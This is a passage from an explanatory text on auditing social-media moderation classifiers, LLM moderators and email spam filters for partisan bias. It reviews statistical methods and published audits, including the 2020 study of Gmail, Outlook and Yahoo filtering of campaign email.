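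An auditor with a platform's logs has a simpler option, because the threshold is a number that the platform's staff chose. The auditor can check whether posts with the same score are equally likely to be violations in both camps. Suppose the platform removes posts scoring above 0.5, and the auditor labels a sample of those scoring between 0.50 and 0.55. If 52% of camp A's posts in that range are violations but only 30% of camp B's are, the platform is removing camp B's posts on weaker evidence, even though it applies the same threshold to everyone. Outsiders without the scores could try the threshold test, using languages or rules in place of police departments.

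### What successful appeals show

Counts of successful appeals cannot replace an outcome test. Although the platform has admitted a mistake in each case, the counts cannot show which camp suffers more mistakes, because one camp's members may appeal far less often.

Agarwal and colleagues treat reversals on appeal as a minimum count of wrongful removals, but point out that this check gives less protection to groups who appeal less. Appeal reviewers work from the same policy and training as the original system, so if both misread a camp's slang, the appeal will fail and the mistake will stay hidden. But some reversals are not admissions of error. A platform may restore a post out of goodwill, after receiving new evidence, or as part of a bulk correction.

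Appeals can still help to prove a gap if the auditor combines them with a labelled sample. Suppose the platform reverses 6,000 removals in camp A on their merits, and the sample shows that camp B had at most 5,300 wrongful removals. If the camps have similar numbers of compliant posts, camp A's false positive rate must be higher than camp B's, because any wrongful removals that went unappealed in camp A would only raise its rate.

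### Which camp breaks which rules

Base rates help show whether behaviour explains a removal gap. In the United States, the evidence is clearest for unreliable news. In *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) checked the links in 3.4 million tweets by American, German and British politicians, posted from 2016 to March 2022, against news site ratings from the company NewsGuard. Among members of Congress, 3.86% of Republicans' links and 0.43% of Democrats' went to untrustworthy sites. The Republican share more than doubled, from 2.4% in 2016–2018 to 5.5% in 2020–2022, and a separately compiled list of unreliable sites showed a similar rise.

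The gap was much smaller elsewhere. Germany's centre-right CDU/CSU had a rate of 0.18% and the centre-left SPD 0.03%, while the British Conservatives had 0.25% and Labour 0.05%. The far-right AfD had rates of 6% to 8%, so comparing "left" with "right" in Germany would hide the main difference, which is between the AfD and the other two parties.

*Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022) found that ordinary Twitter users who shared more conservative sources during the first months of the pandemic also tended to share less factual ones. The correlation was weak, at about 0.2, and hardliners on both sides shared less reliable information than they saw. The gap that Renault and colleagues found in Community Notes is in the same direction.

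Findings on rude or hostile language vary with the platform and with what researchers count. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019. It counts a tweet as toxic if it scored well above average on Perspective, Google's classifier for abusive comments. By that standard, 15.1% of Democrats' tweets were toxic, against 9.8% of Republicans'. Liberal users were also more likely than conservatives to retweet the toxic ones. Chang and colleagues warn that a toxicity filter could therefore reduce sharing much more on one side than on the other.

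Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, examined 261,501 posts and 2.4 million direct replies on X during the 2024 election campaign. Republican posts were more toxic than Democratic ones, but the difference was tiny and reached statistical significance because the sample was huge. Democratic posts attracted more toxic replies. Replies across party lines were more toxic than replies within a party, in both directions. At the median, Democrats' replies to Republicans were a little more toxic than Republicans' replies to Democrats, but Republicans sent 3.7 times as many. An auditor could therefore name either party as the more hostile, depending on whether they measure original posts, the typical cross-party reply or the total number of such replies.

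| Measure | Left | Right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to untrustworthy sites, members of Congress | 0.43% | 3.86% | Lasser and colleagues |
| Toxic tweets, members of Congress | 15.1% | 9.8% | Chang and colleagues |
| Median toxicity of election posts on X | 0.129 | 0.144 | Singh and colleagues |
| Median toxicity of replies to the other party on X | 0.263 | 0.237 | Singh and colleagues |

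Findings from other studies are just as mixed. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) reports a mean toxicity score of 0.252 for people who commented only on liberal channels, against 0.215 for those who commented only on conservative ones. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) reports that Democrats were less toxic than Republicans in election discussions on Twitter, with little partisan difference on Reddit. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that left-leaning users were the more toxic group on that platform, and suggests this may be because they make up more of its users. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found that the gap between left and right varied by issue and was wider for violent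 language than for harassment.

None of these figures measures how often people break a platform's rules. Most platforms allow links to low-quality news sites. Few would forbid one of the most toxic Democratic tweets in Chang and colleagues' data, in which Representative Maxine Waters said that "moron" was too complimentary a word for Trump.

Another weakness of the toxicity figures is that they come from classifiers much like the ones an audit is meant to check. Suppose the platform's classifier and the researcher's both mistake a harmless sporting phrase for a threat, and the phrase appears in 20,000 of camp B's posts. The platform removes them all, the researcher counts them all as violations, and the removals look deserved. The same thing happens when an AI labeller shares the classifier's mistakes. To get a credible base rate, researchers need reference labels for a random sample of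 posts, with each post judged separately under each rule.

### Choosing what to control for

Without reference labels, researchers usually compare removal rates after adjusting for other variables, such as swear words or the number of user reports. The choice of variables can create an apparent gap or hide a real one.

Suppose a rule forbids insults aimed at private individuals but allows insults aimed at politicians. An auditor collects 10,000 insulting posts from each camp.

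| Target of the insult | Camp A: posts | Camp A: removed | Camp B: posts | Camp B: removed | Removal rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private individual | 1,000 | 600 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 60% |
| Politician | 9,000 | 90 | 7,000 | 70 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 690 | 10,000 | 1,870 | |

If the auditor does not record the target of each insult, the platform appears to remove camp B's insults 2.7 times as often as camp A's. The gap disappears when the auditor compares posts with the same kind of target. Leaving out the target causes omitted-variable bias.

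As a second example, suppose the auditor has 100,000 compliant posts from each camp. Camp B's opponents mass-report its posts, and the platform's system is more likely to remove a post that users have reported.

| Compliant posts | Camp A: posts | Camp A: removed | Camp B: posts | Camp B: removed | Removal rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by users | 5,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
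| Not reported | 95,000 | 95 | 80,000 | 80 | 0.1% |
| All | 100,000 | 195 | 100,000 | 480 | |

Camp B's compliant posts are 2.5 times as likely to be removed as camp A's. An auditor who adjusts for reports will find no difference, because the adjustment removes the effect of the mechanism that harms camp B. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias.

The arithmetic in the two tables is the same, so no statistical test can show that the first adjustment is right and the second wrong. The first is right because the rule mentions the target of an insult, whereas the rule does not mention reports. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) quotes Ayres on a similar problem in an employment case. Duke Power, an American utility, required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black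 workers. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled the requirement illegal because it had little to do with doing the job well. A study that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap, hiding the effect of the requirement the court was judging.

Jung and colleagues propose a method that includes every variable but limits its influence. For moderation, the auditor would use all the available information, including reports, to estimate the probability that each post is a violation according to the reference labels, and then compare removal rates for posts with the same probability. Reports would count only as far as they predict real violations. In the second table they predict nothing, since every post is compliant, and the 2.5-fold gap remains. In the first table the target of the insult determines whether a post is a violation, and the gap disappears, as it should. Finally, the auditor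 would calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect the decisions to overturn the result.

When Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, they found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. This gap was substantially larger than the gap estimated by an ordinary regression that controlled for all available variables.

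The method still depends on the labels, so a biased panel will produce biased probabilities. An outsider without labels can at least show how much the answer depends on a disputed variable, such as dislikes in the YouTube study by Jiang and colleagues. For the second table, an honest auditor would report both ratios, 2.5 before adjusting for reports and 1.0 after, and explain that the choice between them depends on whether mass reporting by opponents can justify removing a compliant post.

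## Testing a classifier with matched posts

An auditor can avoid the problem of base rates by writing the test posts as matched pairs that differ only in a political feature. Each pair has one post for each camp, so both camps have the same number of violations and the same number of compliant posts.

An auditor who uses matched posts still needs reference labels that show whether each post breaks the rules. Suppose the classifier removes "Republican politicians are clowns" and leaves up "Democratic politicians are clowns". These decisions are inconsistent, but which one is wrong depends on the rule. If the rule allows insults aimed at politicians, removing the first post is a false positive, and if it forbids them, leaving up the second is a false negative. The auditor should analyse pairs of compliant posts separately from pairs of violations, because the former measure a gap in false positive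 rates and the latter a gap in false negative rates.

### Building the pairs

The easiest pairs swap the target, as in the example above. To test whether the speaker's politics matter, the auditor keeps the rest of the post the same and varies a cue about its author, such as "As a lifelong Republican" or "As a lifelong Democrat" at the start. Slogans are harder to pair because each belongs to one camp, so the auditor has to find a counterpart from the other. "Abolish ICE" and "Abolish the IRS" both call for closing a federal agency, but one agency deports people and the other collects taxes, so a critic could reasonably deny that the slogans are equivalent.

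*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial moderation services, set two conditions for matched pairs. Both versions must have the same or a neutral meaning, with no hidden insult, and the swapped word must not interact with the rest of the sentence. "Democrats want to take your guns" and "Republicans want to take your guns" fail as a pair because only the first is a familiar accusation. The study used mostly short, explicit sentences, where such interactions are less likely. It swapped only neutral names for groups, because equivalent insults are hard to construct. Political nicknames pose the same problem, since they are rarely equally harsh on both sides.

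The auditor can check the pairs with a panel that has equal numbers from each party. Each rater should see only one version of a pair, because someone who sees both may guess the purpose of the test and try to be consistent. If the panel finds one version clearly nastier, the auditor should rewrite the pair or drop it. Since raters' politics affect their labels, the auditor should also compare the two versions within each party's ratings.

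Neutral cues need checking too. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, studied how often ChatGPT refused requests from users who mentioned facts about themselves. Naming a favourite American football team could change the refusal rate much as stating a political ideology did, apparently because the model inferred the user's politics from the team. An auditor who used "As a Chargers fan" as a neutral control might therefore be testing a political cue by accident.

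### Thresholds and repeated runs

The choice of threshold can matter more than any difference between the parties. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the toxicity of 28,619 comments from news sites on a scale from 1 to 5. Human raters had found all of the comments harmless, and none contained offensive words. Counting ratings of 4 or more as toxic produced 261 false positives (0.9%), while counting ratings of 3 or more produced 4,351 (15%). Asking the model for a yes or no answer instead produced 1,589 (5.6%).

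A gap between parties may appear at one threshold and vanish at another, so the auditor should use the platform's own threshold if possible. Otherwise, the auditor should choose a main threshold before seeing any results and report results at several others as well. The test posts should include borderline cases. Hartmann and colleagues found that swapping a group's name mostly moved the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, probably because a sentence that already scores close to 1 has little room to rise.

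A language model can classify the same post differently from one run to the next, so the auditor should submit each version of a post several times in random order, use the majority decision, and record the date and the model's version. Ten runs of 500 pairs still give a sample of 500 pairs, because the extra runs only measure how inconsistent the classifier is.

### Analysing the pairs whose decisions differ

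An auditor could submit 2,000 pairs of compliant posts, with the same insult aimed at Republicans in one post and at Democrats in the other. "Camp" here means the target's party, whereas the model specification used the author's.

| | Democratic version removed | Democratic version left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican version removed | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Republican version left up | 20 | 1,875 | 1,895 |
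| Total | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |

The false positive rates are 5.25% for posts about Republicans and 4.0% for posts about Democrats. The classifier treated both versions alike in 1,935 pairs, and these do not help to show which party it treats worse. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar devised in 1947, uses only the other 65. If the party made no difference, the removed version would be the Republican one about half the time, as with tosses of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

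(45 − 20)² / (45 + 20) = 9.6

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value of 9.6 or more about 0.2% of the time. An auditor who ignored the matching and treated the posts as two separate samples of 2,000 would get a p-value of 0.06 and might report no difference. When only a couple of dozen pairs have split decisions, an exact calculation with the coin-toss probabilities is safer.

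The ratio of the two false positive rates is 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.10 to 1.56. The party affects the decision, but the verdict is still "undecided" under the model specification's margin.

If the auditor makes 2,000 pairs from 20 templates, one odd template can produce dozens of split decisions. The calculation should therefore allow for clustering by template, as it would for several posts by one account.

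### Comments attributed to a Republican or a Democrat

Wang and colleagues used matched comments to test whether an author's party affects a language model's decisions. They first collected harmless comments of fewer than ten words that a model had wrongly called toxic, and asked the same model who had most likely written each one and in what situation. They then measured whether the scene the model invented was closer in meaning to a given topic than the comment was. All three models they studied tended to add politics to the scenes, and to move them closer to Republicans than to Democrats. But an invented scene need not reflect the reason for a decision, so they followed up with an experiment.

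One study used a random sample of 5,000 harmless comments from Civil Comments, a public collection from about fifty English-language news sites. Each model rated every comment for toxicity from 1 to 5 with each of five different openings in front of it, and the threshold for a flag was 4. Every flag counts as a false positive because human raters had found all the comments harmless.

| Opening | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
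|---|---|---|---|
| "In a discussion about something, someone commented:" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| "In a discussion about workplace, a colleague commented:" | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:" | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| "In a discussion about politics, a Democrat commented:" | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:" | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

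The Republican opening raised GPT-3.5's false positive rate by 1.16 percentage points over the neutral opening, and the Democratic opening raised it by 0.38 points. The increases were 0.16 and 0.00 points for GPT-4, and 1.06 and 0.18 points for Llama, an open model from Meta. Wang and colleagues call the openings topic cues, but both party versions are about politics and differ in the speaker's party.

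The published standard errors compare each opening with the neutral one, so they don't directly test the Republican opening against the Democratic one, but the totals allow a rough check. GPT-3.5 flagged 107 comments with the Republican opening and 68 with the Democratic one. McNemar's statistic is lowest if the model never flagged the same comment both times, and even then it is 39² / 175 = 8.7, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. For Llama, with 331 flags against 287, the statistic is at least 3.1. It is probably above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, because the model presumably flagged many of the same comments both times.

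GPT-4 flagged 38 comments with the Republican opening and 30 with the Democratic one. The difference would be statistically significant if all 30 were among the 38, but not if the two sets barely overlapped. The paper does not report the overlap, so the finding for GPT-4 is weak.

Much of the effect also applies to political speech in general. Attributing a comment to an unnamed "politician" nearly doubled GPT-3.5's false positive rate, and for GPT-4 it had a slightly larger effect than naming a Republican.

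A cue about the speaker can also legitimately change what a comment means. "Democrats have ruined this city" is an attack on opponents if a Republican writes it and self-criticism if a Democrat does. If the sample contained more complaints about Democrats than about Republicans, labeling the author a Republican would make more of the comments look hostile. The experiment used only one template, and because all the comments were harmless, it provides no evidence about missed violations. Posts on real platforms seldom come with a label giving the author's party, although a platform could give the model the author's profile or earlier posts.

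All three models date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced. Newer research suggests that a model may not need an explicit cue. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) examined how a language model represents 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Tam found a single direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Positions along this direction correctly distinguished a random Republican tweet from a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing this component while the model was writing shifted its output. A classifier built on such a model could therefore respond to an author's party even when nobody names it, but Tam tested the text the model generated, not its moderation decisions.

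In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but gave no such warning for similar links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the incident as *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. Unlike tests that send identical fundraising emails through spam filters, this unplanned comparison involved two different websites, so something other than party could have triggered the warning. Still, the error caused political harm whatever its cause.

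### The same insult aimed at each side

The most direct test of Democrats against Republicans as targets is David Rozado's *Danger in the Machine* (2023), written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado tested OpenAI's moderation system as of January 2023. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults, then aimed the same insults at each of many groups. The system gave the insults higher hate scores when they targeted liberals rather than conservatives, and Democrats rather than Republicans.

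Rozado's ranking of groups placed the left-wing name above its right-wing counterpart in all six mirrored pairs, including "leftists" and "rightists", and "Democrat voters" and "Republican voters". But the order could reverse when the names were not mirrored. Insults aimed at "right-wing people" scored higher on average than insults aimed at "leftists", and "conservatives" ranked above "Democrats". An auditor who used only one pair of names, carelessly matched, could have reported the opposite result.

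Rozado's charts plot average scores, although their captions describe the likelihood that the system flags a sentence. A difference in scores affects users only when it carries one version over the threshold. The party labels explained 2.4% of the variation in scores, and the ideological labels 6.6%. The p-values are very small, but the test treats every sentence as independent even though the same adjectives and templates recur throughout. The experiment also does not show which decisions were wrong, because that depends on the hate-speech rule. If the rule does not protect political affiliation, many of these insults are compliant and the system made more false positives on insults to Democrats, whereas if it protects both parties equally, the system missed more abuse of Republicans.

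The same report is often cited for finding that 14 of 15 political questionnaires classified ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. That is evidence about the opinions a chatbot expresses, and a model whose answers favour higher taxes might still apply a rule against threats evenly. Rozado also made a right-leaning version of a related OpenAI model with fewer than 600 examples and less than $300 of computing. A platform that tunes a model for its own purposes may therefore change the model's political leaning without intending to.

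In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and general-purpose models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. The hateful sentences began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, added a hostile phrase and sometimes called for action against the group. Seventeen of the groups were ideological, but the main text does not compare Democrats with Republicans.

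Mistral's moderation service gave sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.943, while OpenAI's gave the same sentences 0.417. Scores from different vendors are not on a common scale, so part of that gap is calibration. Comparisons within one system can be more informative, but they also have to account for the rule being enforced. OpenAI's service scored the same abuse at 0.814 when it targeted Christians. That difference does not by itself show a bias towards the right, because the two groups are not a matched pair of political camps. Hate-speech rules usually protect religion and seldom protect being "woke".

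Fasching and Lelkes also found that general-purpose models used different thresholds for different groups. They asked each model for both a score and a yes-or-no decision, then estimated the score at which "no" turned into "yes". For Mistral Large, that threshold was about 0.4 for Christians and "woke people" and about 0.5 for Asians. The dedicated services from OpenAI and Mistral seemed to apply fixed thresholds, at about 0.40 and 0.63, so any difference between groups came from the scores. An auditor who records only scores, or only decisions, could miss one of these two sources of unequal treatment.

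The systems' scores also differed for positive sentences about "alt-right members", which averaged 0.957 from Mistral's moderation service and 0.000 from GPT-4o. The Mistral score seems to depend on the group's name alone, so a news report that mentions the alt-right neutrally might also score high.

### Language models with a political persona

A platform that moderates with a language model can assign the model a role in its instructions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* tested the effect of political roles. The researchers gave six open models short descriptions of invented characters and had the models answer a political questionnaire in character. They then selected the most extreme characters and had the models moderate posts while playing them. One test used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that human raters had all labelled hateful. The table gives the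 share of those posts that the three text-only models flagged.

| Target of the abuse | Llama 8B, left persona | Llama 8B, right persona | Qwen 32B, left persona | Qwen 32B, right persona | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 45.1% | 51.4% | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 54.0% | 37.3% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
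| Conservatives | 56.2% | 42.0% | 43.4% | 50.9% | 53.9% | 61.6% |

The smallest model flagged more of everything when it had a left-wing persona. The two larger models flagged more of the abuse aimed at their persona's own side. With a right-wing persona, the largest model missed 51% of the abuse of Democrats and 32% of the abuse of Republicans. With a left-wing persona, it missed 35% of the abuse of Democrats and 45% of the abuse of Republicans.

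Both personas judged the same posts, so comparisons between personas are matched. Comparisons between targets use different posts, and those attacking Democrats may be more or less explicit than those attacking Republicans. The 70B model's higher rate for Republicans under the right-wing persona could partly reflect easier posts, but that would not explain why the order reverses under the left-wing persona.

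The table also has no results for a model without a persona, so it does not show whether an ordinary moderation prompt favours either party. Averaging the left and right columns would not give that result, because the extreme left-wing and right-wing personas may not shift the model equally far from its usual behaviour. Every post was hateful, so the test measures missed violations but not false positive rates.

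It does show that a company could overlook such a shift if it monitored only overall accuracy. On a separate set of 10,000 general posts, where the researchers did test the models without personas, adding personas hardly changed average accuracy. For the Qwen model, it went from 80.8% to 81.3%.

### Where a matched test can mislead

Template sentences are shorter and blunter than most of what people post. A classifier might treat "All Republicans are liars" and "All Democrats are liars" identically, yet treat sarcasm, memes and long arguments from the two camps differently. Auditors can get closer to real speech by swapping the party names in actual posts, but those posts refer to particular people and events, so fewer of the pairs will be equivalent.

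Some posts have no equivalent about the other party because the parties' situations differ. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Donald Trump of felonies, and no jury has convicted Joe Biden of any. When the jury returned its verdict, "A jury convicted Trump" was accurate and "A jury convicted Biden" was false, so a system that labeled only the second as misinformation would have enforced the rule correctly. Similarly, when one party holds the presidency, a threat against the sitting president is not equivalent to a threat against the defeated candidate. Restricting the test to clearly matched pairs leaves out these cases, which include some of the posts people argue about most.

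Matching can also remove the cause of unequal error rates from the test. Suppose a classifier mistakes a harmless idiom for a threat, and the idiom appears in 2% of camp A's compliant posts but only 0.2% of camp B's. If the auditor puts the idiom into a matched pair, the classifier removes both versions and the pair counts as equal treatment. On the platform, this mistake alone produces a false positive rate ten times as high for camp A. A matched test can show that a party's name or an author's stated politics changes a decision, but a classifier that passes it may still make more mistakes on one camp's ordinary posts.

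### From a vendor's interface to a live platform

Most of these experiments sent text to a vendor's interface, so their results may not apply to a platform that sets its own threshold or adds other signals. Hartmann and colleagues found signs that the thresholds cause many of the errors. In one dataset where most of the hate was implicit, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one about 83% of the time, so a client with a lower threshold would get quite different error rates from the same classifier.

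Their audit sent more than five million queries to five services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, between March and August 2024. The eight groups they studied were defined by race, religion, sex, sexuality and disability, and none was political. To create matched pairs, the researchers replaced words for these groups with words for the corresponding majority, which gave 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

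Most of the minority words raised the hate score, though the size of the effect varied by service. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, against 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Classifiers probably raise the score because such words mostly appear in abuse in their training data. In the real posts that Hartmann and colleagues used, human raters had labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral names for these groups as hate speech. A party's name could become associated with hate in the same way if it appears more often than other parties' names in hostile training examples, and an auditor could test for this with the same method.

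Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested a filter on a working platform. The filter was AutoMod, a tool that streamers on the live-streaming service Twitch can switch on to hold back unwanted chat messages. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent about 300,000 messages to their own streams, which had no outside viewers, to avoid exposing the public to abuse. One automated account sent the messages, another recorded which ones got through, and a third collected AutoMod's reasons for blocking the rest.

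This audit tested four filters, which covered disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender, so it did not test political groups either. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. The researchers then took 110 slur-free hateful messages that it had missed and replaced each group's ordinary name with a slur, and AutoMod blocked all 110. It also blocked at least 89.5% of educational or supportive sentences containing sensitive words, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses. Changing the order of the messages never changed a decision, which suggests randomness was not a problem with this filter.

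In the live test, some messages, including 55% of the hateful ones about sexuality and gender, appeared neither in the chat nor among AutoMod's blocked messages. The researchers suspect that an undocumented filter covering the whole service removed them first. An auditor who tested only AutoMod's classifier through an interface would have missed this and drawn the wrong conclusion about what Twitch's users see.

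The same arrangement could carry political pairs, with one party's name in half the messages and the other's in the rest, but few platforms allow it. Shukla and colleagues searched the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts for a private place to test and moderation tools that a user can configure, and found only Twitch and Reddit suitable. Twitch repeatedly banned their automated accounts, and they had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. A test in an empty channel also leaves out reports from hostile users, reviews by human moderators and the history of an established account. Only the platform itself can test matched posts with all of these included.

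## Campaign email in the spam filters of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo

Spam filters are classifiers too, and outsiders can audit them more fully than they can audit a social media platform. Filtered email usually goes to the recipient's spam folder, so the account owner can read both what the filter caught and what it let through, but not email that the service rejected outright. The auditor also knows each sender's camp, because campaign email comes from a candidate with a party.

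*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examined how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo filtered campaign email during the 2020 American election. Republicans later relied on the study in a complaint to a federal agency and a lawsuit against Google.

### 102 accounts and 236 campaigns

The researchers, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, opened 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They varied the ethnicity, age and sex that each account's details suggested, but none of these turned out to matter. A program then signed the accounts up to the mailing lists of 236 campaigns, 126 Democratic and 110 Republican. These were the campaigns of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 78 Senate campaigns and 156 House campaigns. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July 1 and November 30, 2020.

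On each service, the researchers left 22 accounts untouched to see what the filter did by default.

| Service | Democratic emails marked as spam | Republican emails marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Outlook | 95.8% | 75.4% |
| Yahoo | 14.2 points more than Republican | |

Outlook filtered a larger share of Republican email than Gmail did, but Gmail, unlike the other two services, let nearly all Democratic email through. Gmail's spam rate for Republican email rose as the election approached, and its rate for each party tended to be higher in weeks when that party sent more email (a correlation of about 0.45).

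Others have often misquoted these numbers. *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?* (Colvin and Liedtke, 2022) gave Gmail's rates as roughly 10% and 77%, which are upper limits from the paper's introduction, not the averages. The review site EmailTooltester wrote that a right-leaning candidate's email was 59.3% more likely to end up in Gmail's spam folder, but the gap was 59 percentage points, which made a Republican email about eight times as likely to go to spam.

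The effective sample is smaller than 318,108 emails, because the accounts had the same subscriptions and mostly received copies of the same messages, about 3,100 each. The similar results across the 22 Gmail accounts show that the filter was consistent but add little evidence about how it treated the parties. The 236 campaigns are closer to being independent observations. The 59-point gap is still far too large to be chance, unless a few very active campaigns sent most of the email.

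Email filters can treat campaigns from the same party very differently. In an earlier test with a single Gmail account, the news site The Markup (2020) compared emails from Democrats running for president. Gmail put 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails in the primary inbox but more than 90% of those from Bernie Sanders and Amy Klobuchar in the promotions tab.

### Matching similar emails

Differences in how the parties write might explain the gap. To check, Iqbal and colleagues matched emails by propensity score (here, the estimated probability that an email came from a particular party), as Jiang and colleagues did with YouTube comments. For each service, they paired emails from the party it filtered more with emails from the other party that had nearly the same score, and discarded emails without a close match.

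They did this seven times. One round used ten features of the emails' form, including length, readability, capital letters, links, images and whether the subject line began with "Re:" or "Fwd:". The other six used words typical of particular kinds of content, such as fundraising, policy issues or getting out the vote.

Matching left most of the gaps close to their original size. Gmail's shrank by about 17 points for emails about campaigns and events and 16 points for those about policy issues, but stayed above 40 points in both. Gmail had marked almost every Republican email about Lindsey Graham, South Carolina or the "radical left" as spam. Democrats had written few emails on those topics, so most of the Republican ones had no counterpart and dropped out of the matched sets.

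The matching did not take the sender into account. More than 80% of each party's email went out through four marketing services, and only two of the four (Amazon's and Mailgun) were common to both parties. Iqbal and colleagues did not match on the service because they thought it highly unlikely that a filter would penalise an email for coming through one of these large companies. But filters also judge the sender's own domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, and two emails matched on length and vocabulary can come from domains with very different records of complaints.

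### Reading, reporting and rescuing

The other 12 accounts on each service tested whether the recipient's behaviour changes the filter, with four accounts for each kind of behaviour. Four read every email daily from August. Another four moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder every five days from mid-September, and the last four moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. For Gmail the results were:

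| What the account did | Democratic emails marked as spam | Republican emails marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Read everything | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
| Moved inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Rescued emails from spam | 0% | 5.3% |

A Gmail user who moved Republican emails out of the spam folder could therefore get nearly all of them in the inbox, although few people check their spam folders often enough to do so. In Outlook, moving emails out of spam cut the spam rate by only 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans, which slightly widened the gap in the Republicans' favour. Doing so also had little effect in Yahoo, but Yahoo's spam rates for the two parties became almost equal when the accounts reported every email as spam.

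These percentages are rough because each group had only four accounts. Gmail's response was still large enough to show that its filter gives heavy weight to what a recipient does. It may also give heavy weight to what other recipients have done, which the researchers could not observe.

### Were the filtered emails mistakes?

Whether a spam label counts as an error depends on the standard, as it does for posts. If signing up for a list makes its emails legitimate, every spam label in the study is a false positive, and the percentages for untouched accounts are false positive rates. The sample then contains no spam, so it cannot be used to measure how much spam the filters miss.

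Google defines spam as whatever the user does not want. The test accounts had no real users, so there were no preferences to judge the filtering against. Iqbal and colleagues deliberately set aside the services' own definitions. Under Google's definition, their percentages are removal rates, and whether the removals were correct depends on what real recipients wanted.

Suppose two campaigns, A and B, each email a million Gmail users. Of B's recipients, 900,000 signed up and want the email. Only 300,000 of A's did, because A bought the rest of its list. Many of A's other recipients report its email as spam, and the filter starts sending it to everyone's spam folder by default. The filter is then wrong for the 300,000 people who want A's email and the 100,000 who don't want B's, and right for everyone else. An auditor who signs up to both lists will find all of A's emails in the spam folder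 and all of B's in the inbox, although the filter took no account of party. The 300,000 people who signed up for A's email still don't get it in their inboxes, partly because A bought the other addresses.

Google (2022) raised this kind of objection in its reply to the Republicans' complaint. It said that users' reports are key to its filters, and that the study had not examined those reports or the settings that senders control, such as whether they authenticate their email. That is a strong objection. Google also objected that 34 accounts could not represent 1.5 billion users, which is weaker because the untouched accounts agreed so closely with one another.

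Iqbal and colleagues conclude that the sender's political affiliation appears to play some role in the filters' decisions, and say the filters may have learned from voters who marked certain campaigns as spam. They write that they have "no reason to believe that there were deliberate attempts" by the services to influence voters. In the published version, they add that they could not determine how much other users' spam reports, or the volume of email each campaign sent, had influenced the results. One of the researchers, Muhammad Shahzad, told the *Washington Post* that Gmail "isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed".

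### The complaint and the lawsuit

In April 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's two congressional campaign committees took the study to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. Corporations may not give federal candidates anything of value to influence an election. The committees argued that Google had made an illegal contribution to Biden and other Democrats by filtering Republican email.

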